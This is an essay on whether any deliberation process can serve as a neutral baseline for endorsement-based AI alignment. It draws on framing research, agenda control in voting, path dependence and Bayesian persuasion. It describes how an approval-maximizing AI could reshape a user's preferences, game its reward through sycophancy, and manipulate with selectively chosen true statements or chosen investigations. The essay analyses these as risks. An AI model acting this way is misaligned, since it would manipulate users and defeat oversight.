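# Whether any deliberation process can serve as a neutral, unmanipulated baseline

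## The proposal, and four meanings of a neutral baseline

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems act as people want them to, and much of it depends on what "want" should mean. Some proposals have an AI aim for what people would endorse, meaning what they would approve of after thinking the matter over with decent information and without being manipulated. Such proposals need a deliberation process, which specifies how a person or group reaches a conclusion, including what they hear, in what order, from whom and for how long. They also need a baseline, the conclusion or state of mind against which to measure the AI's effect on someone's views. The result of a neutral deliberation process can serve as that baseline. If no process is neutral, the proposals depend on someone defining "without being manipulated" tightly enough that a capable AI cannot exploit gaps in the definition.

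### Why aim at endorsement

A developer could choose an easier target and score the AI on a measured result, such as hours of use or the share of customers who renew. These figures stand in for something people care about, and an AI can raise them while failing to provide it. The developer could instead score the AI on people's present wishes. In the best-known method of this sort, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers fit a model that predicts which answers people prefer, then train the AI to score well on that model.

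*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that present wishes are a poor guide because a person has several layers of them: passing urges, practical goals, a sense of who one is, and general values. These layers can conflict. For example, people often plan to wait for the better of two rewards while both are far off, then take the sooner one when it becomes available. An assistant that serves whichever wish is strongest at the moment will please its user at first but disappoint them later. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a constraint called reflective endorsement, which requires that the person support how things went, judging by the preferences they hold at the end of the period.

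A more idealized version replaces the actual later self with an imagined one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that works out what someone would want if they were better informed or had thought harder, but considers this only a partial solution. *Position* (2026) bases its case for accuracy and honesty in AI on the claim that people aspire to these when they reflect on the AI they would want to meet, even if they reward flattery in the moment.

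The difficulty is that approval is something an AI can change. Kanwal and Tran put this in a short formula. Let x be the state of the world, θ the person's preferences and b the person's beliefs, each at time t. Let a be the AI's action and m the form of the interaction, meaning how the system presents information and frames options. The next state then follows a probability distribution

P(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁ | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ).

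The preferences θ appear on both sides of the bar. The AI's action changes both the world the person will judge and the preferences they will use to judge it.

Suppose an AI helps someone find a flat, and its score is the tenant's approval after a year. The best flat available would earn 7 out of 10 by the tenant's present standards. A duller one would earn 5, but the AI could use months of well-aimed remarks to change those standards until the tenant rated it 9. A system that maximizes final approval would choose the duller flat and make the remarks, because that yields the higher score. This requires no ill will. Optimizing for current preferences does not remove the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that an AI doing so may shift those preferences too, and they see no obvious way to distinguish legitimate shifts from illegitimate ones. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what pleases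 them, is a familiar, mild form of this behavior. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) classes it as a case of AI models gaming their reward.

An imagined process looks safer here, because an AI gains nothing by influencing the real tenant if its score depends on what an undisturbed tenant would conclude. But somebody has to specify that process by choosing the facts, their order, the arguments the person hears and when to stop. The same choices arise in Paul Christiano's proposals for a protected setting in which people can think. Each choice may change the conclusion. Kanwal and Tran review research in which the wording and order of survey questions changed the answers, and they infer that asking people for their preferences already intervenes in those preferences. If two equally respectable processes lead the same person to opposite conclusions, "what the person would endorse" has two answers,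 and the choice of process determines which one is used.

### Four things "neutral" can mean

Whether a process could be neutral depends on which of several quite different properties the word refers to.

- No influence: the process leaves the person's beliefs and wants just as they would have been without it.
- Independence from arbitrary choices: the person would reach the same conclusion if the facts came in another order, or in other words with the same content.
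- No steering: nobody shapes the process in order to bring about a particular conclusion.
- Approval: the person accepts the procedure, whatever comes out of it.

A surgeon's explanation of an operation can be neutral in one of these meanings but not in another. Of every 100 patients who have the operation, 90 survive it and 10 die. The patient does not know this, so telling the patient anything useful changes a belief, and the surgeon cannot meet the "no influence" standard. Suppose the surgeon mentions a 90% survival rate out of habit, with no stake in the decision. The surgeon is not steering the patient, but if this patient would have refused on hearing of a 10% death rate, the decision depended on an arbitrary choice of words. Now suppose a frightened patient has already half decided and asks the surgeon to put things hopefully and talk away the last doubts. This patient approves of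 how the decision is being made, even though the surgeon is steering it throughout.

Approval leaves the matter to the person concerned, but the setting in which people give it can affect it. *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents* reports a trial in which 220 participants watched videos giving an optimistic and a pessimistic account of the outlook for a very premature infant. Of these, 196 preferred the optimistic one. After statistical adjustment, the probability of preferring it was 96% when it came second and 82% when it came first. A large majority preferred optimism in either order, so anyone designing a procedure for this group could be fairly confident of the overall preference. For roughly one participant in seven, though, the preference seems to have depended on the order.

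### Whether influence is avoidable

Philosophers and policy researchers have already argued about much of this in the debate over nudges. A nudge is a small change in how options appear that predictably affects what people choose, while leaving every option open at about the same cost. The standard example is a cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level. Critics complain that this manipulates the customers, and defenders answer that something has to go at eye level. Sunstein (2015), who introduced the idea with Richard Thaler, argues in *The Ethics of Nudging* that it is pointless to object to nudging as such, since the weather and nature also nudge people, and that one can object only to particular nudges.

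The surgeon's figures are a good test because the two statements describe exactly the same risk. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) reports the classic experiment, which used a choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. The participants were 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians, who were all asked to imagine having the disease. All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living than when they gave the chance of dying.

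Giving both figures, the natural remedy, works less well than one would hope. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, Peng, He and colleagues (2013) asked first-year medical students to choose between an operation that 50 of 100 patients survive, with 40 alive after five years, and radiation that all 100 survive, with 20 alive after five years. The students answered on a scale from 1 (confident in radiation) to 6 (confident in surgery). Those advising a patient averaged 3.41 when they saw survivors, 2.16 when they saw deaths and 3.03 when they saw both. The seemingly balanced version, with both figures, was statistically indistinguishable from survivors alone but clearly different from deaths alone.

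Showing people both survival and mortality figures also does not always shift their preferences in the same direction. When Mazur and Hickam (1990), in *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians*, gave both figures for three points in time, patients leaned the way mortality figures alone would have led them. With figures for six points, both patients and physicians leaned the way survival figures would lead them. Even when both wordings are included, someone must still choose how much detail to give, and no amount is the natural one.

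These results are limited because the participants were only imagining an illness. The direction of the effect also varies. O'Connor, Boyd and colleagues (1985), in *Eliciting Preferences for Alternative Cancer Drug Treatments*, found a framing effect opposite to the one they had predicted. The effect can also be small. When the students in the experiment by Peng and colleagues chose for themselves, their averages ranged only from 2.28 to 2.64, and the differences were not significant. The paper is inconsistent about whether the contrast between choosing and advising is itself significant, so that contrast is weak evidence. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* reports that framing a single attribute has a reliable effect in general, but that the effect shrinks or vanishes once people have direct experience of the thing described. A buyer of minced beef can get that experience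 before choosing, but someone who will have the operation only once cannot.

The premise of the nudge argument therefore holds for the surgeon, who must say one figure before the other and must stop somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) disputes the conclusion with an example. Jones, on a crowded subway car, cannot help bumping into people, but that does not mean he may deliberately bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, a surgeon who cannot avoid affecting patients may still do wrong by choosing words to extract a yes. Sunstein accepts something close to this, leaving room for objections to manipulative interventions, certainly where people have not consented to them.

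This reply seems right to me for ordinary surgeons, but it depends on a feature of Jones's situation that other cases may lack.

Jones has the innocent alternative of standing still and bumping whomever he happens to bump. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, imagine a cafeteria manager, Carolyn, who can predict how customers will respond to every layout, including the one she inherited. Whatever she does, she selects a known effect, so she can't abstain the way a novice who understands only one trick can by not using it. Ivanković and Moles conclude that it makes little moral difference whether she rearranges the food or leaves it alone, and that any complaint her customers have should be about where she steers them.

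They concede that Carolyn could randomize the layout, so that no option gets deliberate help. But a random draw may produce a harmful layout, and once she vetoes the harmful ones she is choosing again. They also doubt that a doctor could randomize the framing of a diagnosis. This seems too pessimistic for the two survival figures, since a surgeon can toss a coin to decide which to say first. The surgeon would no longer be steering the patient through the order of the figures, but the patient's answer would still depend on the toss. The surgeon would also still have to choose which complications to mention and how long to discuss them.

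Carolyn can predict what crowds will choose, but not what any one customer will eat. An AI that has talked with one person for years might predict that person's response to each of many possible sentences, which would put it constantly in Carolyn's position. An AI that talks to people then cannot meet a standard of "no influence", and "no steering" becomes hard to meet because the AI can no longer rely on not knowing what effect its words will have. Independence from arbitrary choices holds up better as a standard. If a patient would give the same answer under every reasonable wording, the surgeon's choice of words did not decide that answer, however much the surgeon's information influenced it. How many questions people answer this consistently is an empirical matter.

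### Optimizing against a definition

If influence is unavoidable, an AI needs some rule for telling acceptable influence from manipulation. People manage with rough rules. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes one, written for training AI, that permits influence only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, and forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses. The rule depends mostly on the words "legitimate" and "exploiting". A new employee could follow it fairly well because a lifetime among other people has taught them what those words mean.

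An AI that optimizes against a definition searches for actions that score well under it, including actions that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose. If we forbid the AI that finds flats in the earlier example from saying anything false, it can still mention the traffic outside the good flat and omit the damp in the dull one. If we also require it to give the drawbacks of both, it can still choose which drawbacks to give last. Every sentence is true and counts as evidence, but the whole is manipulative because the AI selected the sentences for their effect on the tenant's verdict. Checking each sentence separately won't detect this.

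More careful definitions also have gaps. One influential account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, equates manipulation with hidden influence. This covers framing but not nagging or guilt trips, which the victim can hardly fail to notice. These counterexamples give philosophers a reason to revise the theory. But an AI whose score depends on approval and whose only restriction is a ban on hidden influence would be free to use these methods, for example by announcing its aim and then nagging.

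The amount of search also matters. Suppose a definition of non-manipulation is 99.9% accurate, so that one message in a thousand satisfies it while defeating its purpose. A person who thinks of three things to say has about a 0.3% chance of hitting on such a message, and will probably recognize it as underhanded. A system that draws 10,000 candidate messages at random will almost certainly find some, about ten on average. If those raise approval the most, the system will choose one of them every time. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, wants a notion of manipulation that can withstand such gaming, but guesses that none exists, or at least none that would help with the technical problem of alignment.

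## The order of questions: a flying club's vote, opinion polls and trained philosophers

Order is the easiest arbitrary choice to study on its own, because rearranging questions doesn't change their content. The classic demonstration is a vote at a flying club in the United States on the size and make-up of its fleet. Two members, Charles Plott and Michael Levine, describe it in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). Earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still held strong and conflicting opinions, and they were to settle the matter by majority vote in a single meeting. Plott and Levine used their influence over the agenda to pursue their own preferences about the aircraft, and the vote went their way.

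Nobody can vote on several hundred fleets one at a time, so the club voted between sets of options. Suppose the first vote is only on whether the fleet should include any large aircraft. One member's favorite fleet has a single large plane, but they dread a fleet with four and cannot tell how the later votes will go. Some people in that position vote for large aircraft because that set contains their favorite, while others vote against it because it also contains the outcome they fear. Plott and Levine model each voter as following one decision rule or another with some probability. Whoever writes the agenda then needs only a rough forecast of how many people will vote each way at each step.

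The two then tested the model with laboratory votes and concluded from the results that the club's decision was no accident. They wrote that an agenda seemed able to control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", but they did not know the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the influence.

Four decades later, Plott ran a stricter test. In Plott and Merlob (2017), *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, groups of ten people chose one of fifteen options under an administrator who wanted a particular result. The administrator knew only part of what the members preferred, and could not bribe anyone, remove an option or dictate the choice. The administrator could, however, split the group into two subcommittees, pick their members and chairs, and decide which options each would consider. Each subcommittee chose one option by majority vote, and the whole group then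 voted between the two. The groups tended to choose the administrator's target, and the participants thought the procedure fair.

That last finding matters if "neutral" means that people approve of the procedure, because these people approved of one that someone had built to produce a particular answer. Plott and Merlob accept that the same people might strongly reject it if they knew its purpose, so this approval is poor evidence that nobody was steering them.

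### How three voters can reach any of three results

If one voter ranks three options A-B-C, another ranks them B-C-A and a third ranks them C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. In this voting cycle, every option loses to another, so the majority has no overall preferred option. A committee that votes on two options at a time and drops the loser will still get a result.

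| Opening vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The option that enters the vote last wins, so a chair who wants C to win only has to introduce it last. Nobody needs to hear a false statement or change their mind.

This assumes sincere voting, in which people back whichever of the two options they like better. Strategic voters look ahead. If the agenda is A against B, with the winner facing C, the A-B-C voter can see that A would lose to C in the final, and so votes for B, which would beat C. The chair's plan to get C fails. But the order still decides the result, since the other two agendas now produce C and A, so a chair who expects strategic voting can get C by picking a different agenda. Strategic voting is usually believed to weaken the agenda setter greatly,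 but *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* shows that this belief depends on considering only one type of agenda. When all the types allowed by ordinary parliamentary practice are considered, agendas have more influence, even over strategic voters.

Adding a fourth option, D, directly below C in everyone's ranking makes things worse. The three voters now rank the options A-B-C-D, B-C-D-A and C-D-A-B, so all of them prefer C to D. If the committee first votes on C against B, B wins. A then beats B, and D beats A. The committee has chosen D by three proper majority votes, although every member prefers C.

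Richard McKelvey proved that such results are typical once a decision has more than one dimension. A budget, for example, can be a point on a map with taxes on one axis and defense spending on the other. Each voter has a favorite point and prefers budgets closer to it. On a single left-right line, the middle voter's favorite point beats every other, so it wins under any agenda that includes it. On a map with an odd number of voters, a point is unbeaten only if it lies on every median line, meaning every line with no more than half the voters' favorite points on either side. No point meets this condition when three voters' favorite points form a triangle.

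McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that when no point is unbeaten, a chain of majority votes leads from any point on the map to any other. McKelvey's sequel, *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), replaced the assumption about distance with much weaker ones, that voters' preferences vary continuously from point to point and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. An agenda can then reach virtually any point, including points that, like D, everyone likes less than some alternative.

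Under these theorems a route exists, but a chair may not be able to use it. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what total control requires. The chair must know everyone's preferences, and the voters must vote sincerely and respond to differences so small that they barely care about them. The chair must also be free to make as many proposals as the route needs, however widely each differs from the last. Feld and colleagues show that moving a group toward the center of opinion is much easier than moving it away, and that a route outward is often too long to be practical. British and American parliaments normally put the status quo into the voting last. This rule greatly limits the chair's control, because any proposal that wins must then be one that a majority prefers to the status quo.

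Ignorance and limited patience restrict how far human chairs can steer the outcome. An AI chair that knew each participant well would be much less limited by ignorance, so anyone designing a deliberation with one would have to rely more on fixed rules, such as putting the status quo last. Even under that rule, whoever drafts the proposal that faces the status quo has a good deal of freedom, since many different proposals may be able to beat it.

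### The same problem in a single reasoner

Asking one person at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because a person's convictions can conflict much as the members of a committee do. Consider someone who is inclined to believe that fish feel pain (p), that if fish feel pain then angling is wrong (if p then q), and that angling isn't wrong (not q). Each belief seems plausible alone, but they cannot all be true. Suppose this person takes up the questions one by one and keeps to whatever is already settled.

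- With p and "if p then q" settled, the person must conclude that angling is wrong.
- With p and "not q" settled, the person must give up the idea that fish pain would make angling wrong.
- With "if p then q" and "not q" settled, the person must conclude that fish feel no pain.

In every case the person has the same inclinations, uses the same logic and learns no new facts. But one order of questions leads them to change a moral verdict, while another leads them to change a belief about the nervous systems of fish.

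*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2004) turned this into a general theory. Path dependence means that the conclusion depends on the order in which propositions are considered, as well as on the starting point and the evidence. In List's example, a person considers compulsory national service. One argument starts from young people's freedom to plan their lives and leads to the conclusion that the service is unjustifiable, while another starts from the crimes it would prevent and leads to the opposite conclusion. Both arguments are valid, and the person finds every premise plausible and will accept whichever argument comes up first.

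List proves that two orders can lead a person to contradictory verdicts on a proposition if and only if their initial inclinations include one consistent set that implies the proposition and another that implies its negation. Order can have a milder effect when the inclinations are consistent but incomplete. Someone who accepts "p" and "if p then q", but has never formed a view on q, will accept q if it comes up after the other two and may leave it open if it comes up first. Order makes no difference to someone whose inclinations are consistent and already include everything that follows from them.

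That is a high standard, since few people have worked out everything their convictions imply. Much of the point of deliberation is to find conflicts among those convictions, so order is most likely to matter on the questions where people most need to deliberate.

List's model makes the strong assumption that earlier decisions bind later ones. This fits a court that follows precedent or a government that fears losing credibility, but a thoughtful person can go back and revise an earlier judgment. On finding the contradiction about fish, they might drop whichever of the three beliefs they hold least firmly, and the result would then be the same in every order. This seems to be the best defence of reflection against List, but it works only if the order does not affect how firmly they hold each belief. If spending an hour on the suffering of fish makes the first belief feel firmer, going back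 over the argument will not correct the effect of the order.

A group can also be inconsistent when each of its members is consistent. List gives the example of a three-member government in which each member wants to raise a different two of three budgets (education, health and defense). All three oppose a tax rise but agree that raising all three budgets would require one. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise, approve more money for education and health, and then have to refuse it for defense. If they vote on taxes last, they have already approved all three increases by majority and must accept a tax rise that they all oppose.

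Replacing majority voting with another rule does not solve this in general. List proves that no rule for combining views proposition by proposition can treat members equally, allow them any consistent set of views, answer every question and give the same result in every order. The order may still make no difference for many particular groups whose views happen to fit together. *The Condorcet set*, which studies majority voting on connected propositions, finds something like McKelvey's chaos for some types of problem and very regular behavior for others.

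Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the same model to explain framing effects, such as when preferences change because a surgeon speaks of survival instead of death. They argue that each wording brings different background considerations to mind first, and these then constrain the decision. If they are right, speakers who change the wording often also change the order of considerations without noticing.

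### Order effects in opinion polls

In 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half the sample was asked about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first. *Quantum Theory Predicts Answers in Surveys* (2014), a summary from Michigan's State Appellate Defender Office (SADO), reports that with Clinton first, 49% called both men honest and 28% called neither honest. With Gore first, the figures were 56% and 21%.

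The change is modest, but at least seven people in a hundred would have given a different pair of answers in the other order. The number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* describes a larger shift in a December 2008 poll that asked Americans whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. In that poll, 78% said they were dissatisfied, compared with 88% of those who had just answered a question about President George W. Bush's performance. Most people were dissatisfied either way, but on an evenly divided question a ten-point shift would change which side had the majority.

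The Clinton and Gore figures have a curious regularity. The two groups who gave the same answer about both men add up to 77% in either order: 49 + 28 and 56 + 21. Wang and Busemeyer, in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, had predicted this from a theory of judgment, and they call it the QQ equality, for "quantum question". For two yes-or-no questions A and B, with the question asked first written first, it is

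p(A yes, B yes) + p(A no, B no) = p(B yes, A yes) + p(B no, A no).

Reversing the order of the questions may affect how many people say yes to both and how many say no to both, but the total share who give the same answer to both does not change.

Wang and Busemeyer borrow the mathematics of quantum physics, without needing any claim that the brain is a quantum device. In their model, answering a question changes the state of mind from which a person answers the next one. Write A and B for the mathematical operations that stand for answering yes to each question, and 1 − A and 1 − B for answering no. The chance of two yeses with A first depends on the product ABA, and the chance of two noes on (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A). Because doing the same operation twice has the same effect as doing it once (AA = A), these two products add up to

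1 − A − B + AB + BA.

Swapping A and B leaves this sum unchanged, even though each product alone can change when the order of the operations matters. The prediction has no adjustable numbers, so nobody can tune it to fit the data.

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each. According to Inside Science, a news service of the American Institute of Physics, they used 70 surveys, four by Gallup and 66 by the Pew Research Center, and added two experiments of their own. The equality held every time the two questions were asked back to back. It failed, as the theory predicted, in a survey with a third question between them.

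The seventy successes are weaker evidence than they sound, because a survey with no order effect satisfies the equality automatically. Only the surveys in which order changed the answers tested the theory. The Clinton and Gore poll was one of these, and later work supports the result. *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, from July 2026, describes the equality as corroborated in tasks on attitudes, perception and memory. It concludes that order effects reflect how judgment itself works and so are not biases to be corrected.

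If the quantum account is right, people partly form their opinion of Clinton by answering the question, so no earlier answer exists to recover. That would be a problem for the search for a baseline. Pollsters usually assume instead that people already have an opinion and that a preceding question distorts it slightly, in which case a better procedure could recover the undistorted opinion.

The equality doesn't settle this, because models that keep ordinary probability but add random noise and let one question prime the next can also produce it. The quantum account also has a problem. People usually repeat their answer when asked the same question again, even after another question in between, and *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) shows that the conventional version of the theory cannot combine this with order effects. Jerome Busemeyer,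 who helped derive the equality, co-wrote the paper. The polls therefore establish that order changes answers, but leave open whether people have a stable opinion underneath.

### Philosophers who were asked to reflect

Most people who answer a poll have given the question little thought. Defenders of idealized reflection, meaning what a person would conclude with more information, more time or clearer thinking, can reasonably say that they don't have such answers in mind. Professional philosophers are a better test, since they think about hypothetical moral cases for a living and know that their judgments ought to be consistent.

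In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone acts. In one version, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. The order affected the judgments of all three groups by a similar amount. It also influenced which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect.

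The influence on principles is the more troubling result. On a common account of moral reasoning, people test principles against their judgments about cases and adjust both until they agree. If the order of the cases affects the principles as well, the principles cannot serve as an independent check on the judgments.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman then addressed the objection that the philosophers had answered too quickly. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to use the time to consider variants of the scenario and other ways of describing it. Waiting and reflecting this way did not reduce the order effects, or the effects of describing the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers who said they were experts on these issues, or that they had held a stable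 opinion beforehand, were affected as much as the rest.

The experiment undermines the hopes that training makes people immune to order effects and that telling them to think again will correct the problem. It does not refute the idea that months of discussion would bring people to the same view from any starting order. A short wait in the middle of a questionnaire gave these philosophers little chance to reflect, and nobody argued with them or showed them that they would have answered differently in another order. The trolley cases are also unusually sensitive to order, because a verdict on one obviously bears on the other.

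Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022) is slightly more favorable to experts than earlier work. It tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists still showed some of them, but had a small advantage over the laypeople in some cases. Training may therefore help a little with some biases, but it falls far short of the immunity a neutral baseline would need.

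### Random order and averaging

Pollsters' standard remedy is to randomize the order of the questions, which works well for their purposes. Combining the two halves of the Gallup sample gives 52.5% who thought both men honest and 24.5% who thought neither was, and no one at Gallup chose an order that favored either percentage. If pollsters repeat the survey the same way a year later, any change beyond sampling error is not due to the order.

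Randomizing the order also prevents a chair from using it to control the outcome. With the four options A to D, a chair who wants D can guarantee that result by choosing the right order, provided members vote sincerely. If the committee draws the order by lot, D wins in only 2 of the 24 possible orders, or about 8% of the time. When D does win, the committee still ends up with an option that everyone likes less than C.

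Drawing the order at random doesn't stop whoever writes the list from influencing the result. With only A, B and C, a random order gives each option a one-in-three chance. Adding D changes the chances to 25% for A, 42% for B and 25% for C. Someone who favors B can therefore improve its chances by proposing D, which no member ranks first and which has little chance of winning, and then agreeing to a fair draw. An AI could do the same by suggesting one more topic for discussion. Deliberative polls, which give participants balanced briefings before they discuss an issue, can also be influenced by the choice of content as well as its order.

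For a single person, randomizing the order of questions has the same limit as the surgeon's coin toss, because the conclusion may still depend on which order is drawn. The philosopher who saw the pushing case first has no reason to trust the resulting principle more after learning that a computer shuffled the cases.

We cannot remove the effect of order by averaging one person's answers over every possible order, because a person can come to the questions fresh only once. Even ten questions have 3,628,800 possible orders. An AI that simulated the person accurately enough could run many of them. An imagined ideal adviser who samples many possible lives faces the same problem, since the adviser must live them in some order.

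Even with perfect simulations, the average may not be a view that anybody could hold. In the example of the three beliefs about fish and angling, the person gives up whichever belief comes up last, so each belief survives in two thirds of the orders. Taking the majority verdict on each belief therefore restores all three, along with the original contradiction. One can avoid this by reading the averages as degrees of confidence: two thirds that fish feel pain, two thirds that this would make angling wrong, and one third that angling is wrong. Those numbers are coherent, but they come from shuffling the order of the beliefs, not from evidence about fish. An AI deciding whether to book the fishing trip also still needs a rule for turning them into an action.

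Asking the questions in several orders is more useful as a test than as a way of producing an answer. If a person, or a set of similar people, reaches the same conclusion in every order tried, there is some reason to think the conclusion doesn't depend on the order, at least for that list of questions. If the conclusions differ, the person's convictions do not yet settle the matter. An AI aiming at endorsement could then leave the choice open or ask the person which conviction to give up, though the wording of that question could also influence the answer.

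## The choice of what to investigate: a prosecutor and a rational judge

The order effects in polls and among philosophers might only show that people reason badly. If so, a more rational reasoner could still provide a neutral baseline. The usual standard of rationality is Bayes' rule, which determines how much a probability should change given new evidence. A reasoner who follows this rule reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in, but whoever chooses which evidence to gather can still steer that conclusion.

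### Why order drops out, and when it returns

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, which is odds of 3 to 7. For each piece of evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how many times as likely that evidence is if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. Say this number is seven for a fiber match and one third for a neighbor's alibi. If the judge hears about the match first, the odds rise to 21 to 7 (75%), and the alibi then lowers them to 7 to 7 (50%). If she hears the alibi first, the odds fall to 1 to 7 (12.5%), and the match then raises them to 7 to 7 (50%).

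Multiplication gives the same product in either order, but the operations in the quantum model of opinion polls may not. If the two pieces of evidence are related, the strength of the second depends on the first, but their combined strength is the same in either order. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) therefore treats the order in which a Bayesian sees results as irrelevant. The judge must hear both pieces, though. If someone stops the hearing after one, her estimate will be 75% or 12.5%, depending on which she heard.

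Bayes' rule also assumes that she becomes certain of each piece of evidence. A witness who saw a car at dusk may leave her only 80% sure that it was red. For such cases the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that she set a new probability q for the car's being red (E) and recalculate the probability of guilt (H) from it:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q).

The order of testimony can now matter. If one witness leaves her 80% sure that the car was red and the next leaves her 30% sure, she ends at 30%, but in the reverse order she ends at 80%. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) points out that the later testimony overwrites the earlier one. A rival rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl gives each testimony a fixed strength. Starting from even odds, a testimony worth 80% on its own multiplies the odds by 4 and one worth 30% multiplies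 them by 3/7, so she ends at 12 to 7, or about 63%, in either order. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) suggests using Pearl's rule to improve a belief with new evidence and Jeffrey's to correct a belief.

Philosophers disagree about whether this is a defect in Jeffrey's rule. The natural objection, as Pettigrew and Weisberg illustrate it in *Jeffrey Pooling*, is that someone who reads two opinion columns has the same information at the end whichever she reads first, so she should hold the same opinion. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, defends the rule by asking what counts as having the same experience twice. A witness who lowers the judge's confidence from 80% to 30% has given evidence four times as strong as one who lowers it from 50% to 30%. Swapping the order of the two percentages therefore doesn't present the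 same two testimonies in a different order.

That seems a good answer for the two witnesses, but a harder case remains. Suppose the judge later learns that the street lamps made every car look red. She ought to become less confident. But if she had always regarded the lamps and the car's color as unrelated, Jeffrey's rule leaves her at 80%, even though she would have given the sighting little weight had she known about the lamps first. In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, Gallow argues that this kind of failure occurs because neither Bayes' rule nor Jeffrey's covers evidence whose meaning depends on background theory, and proposes a new rule that does.

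### The prosecutor's best investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) opens with an example that has none of these complications. A judge and a prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares only about reaching the right verdict and considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result truthfully. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and what the prosecutor wants.

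Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. The investigation flags a share g of the guilty and a share i of the innocent, for a total of 30g + 70i defendants. The judge convicts flagged defendants if at least half of them are guilty, which means 70i is no more than 30g.

- Flagging more of the guilty adds convictions and also makes a flag more convincing, so the prosecutor flags them all (g = 1).
- Flagging innocent people adds convictions but makes a flag less convincing. With g = 1, he can flag at most 30 of the 70 innocent before the judge stops convicting, so i = 3/7.

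The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants, though she knows only 30 are guilty. No investigation could produce more convictions, because at least half of any group she convicts must be guilty.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Full information | 30 | 0 | 100 |

Bayes' rule permits this because it restricts only the average of the judge's later beliefs, which must equal her starting belief. She ends up 50% confident of guilt for 60 defendants and 0% for the other 40, which averages 30%. The prosecutor loses nothing by clearing those 40 completely, since she would have acquitted them anyway. For the other 60, he raises her belief in their guilt exactly to the point at which she convicts.

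Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this opportunity is common. If someone chooses from a limited set of options, and there is any information the persuader would want to share, the persuader can almost always gain by designing what the other person learns. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) give the example of a drug company deciding which animal tests to run first.

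The prosecutor's gain depends on the judge's threshold. If she convicts only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt, he can get about 33 of every 100 defendants convicted, including about 3 who are innocent. A real criminal court with a high standard of proof would be much harder to steer than the judge in the example.

Requiring the prosecutor to report truthfully does not protect the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that he does at least as well under this requirement as under any other arrangement for communicating with her, including those that let him lie. His reports influence her because she can rely on them. Likewise, an AI that never lies could have more influence through its choice of what to look up than an AI that nobody trusts.

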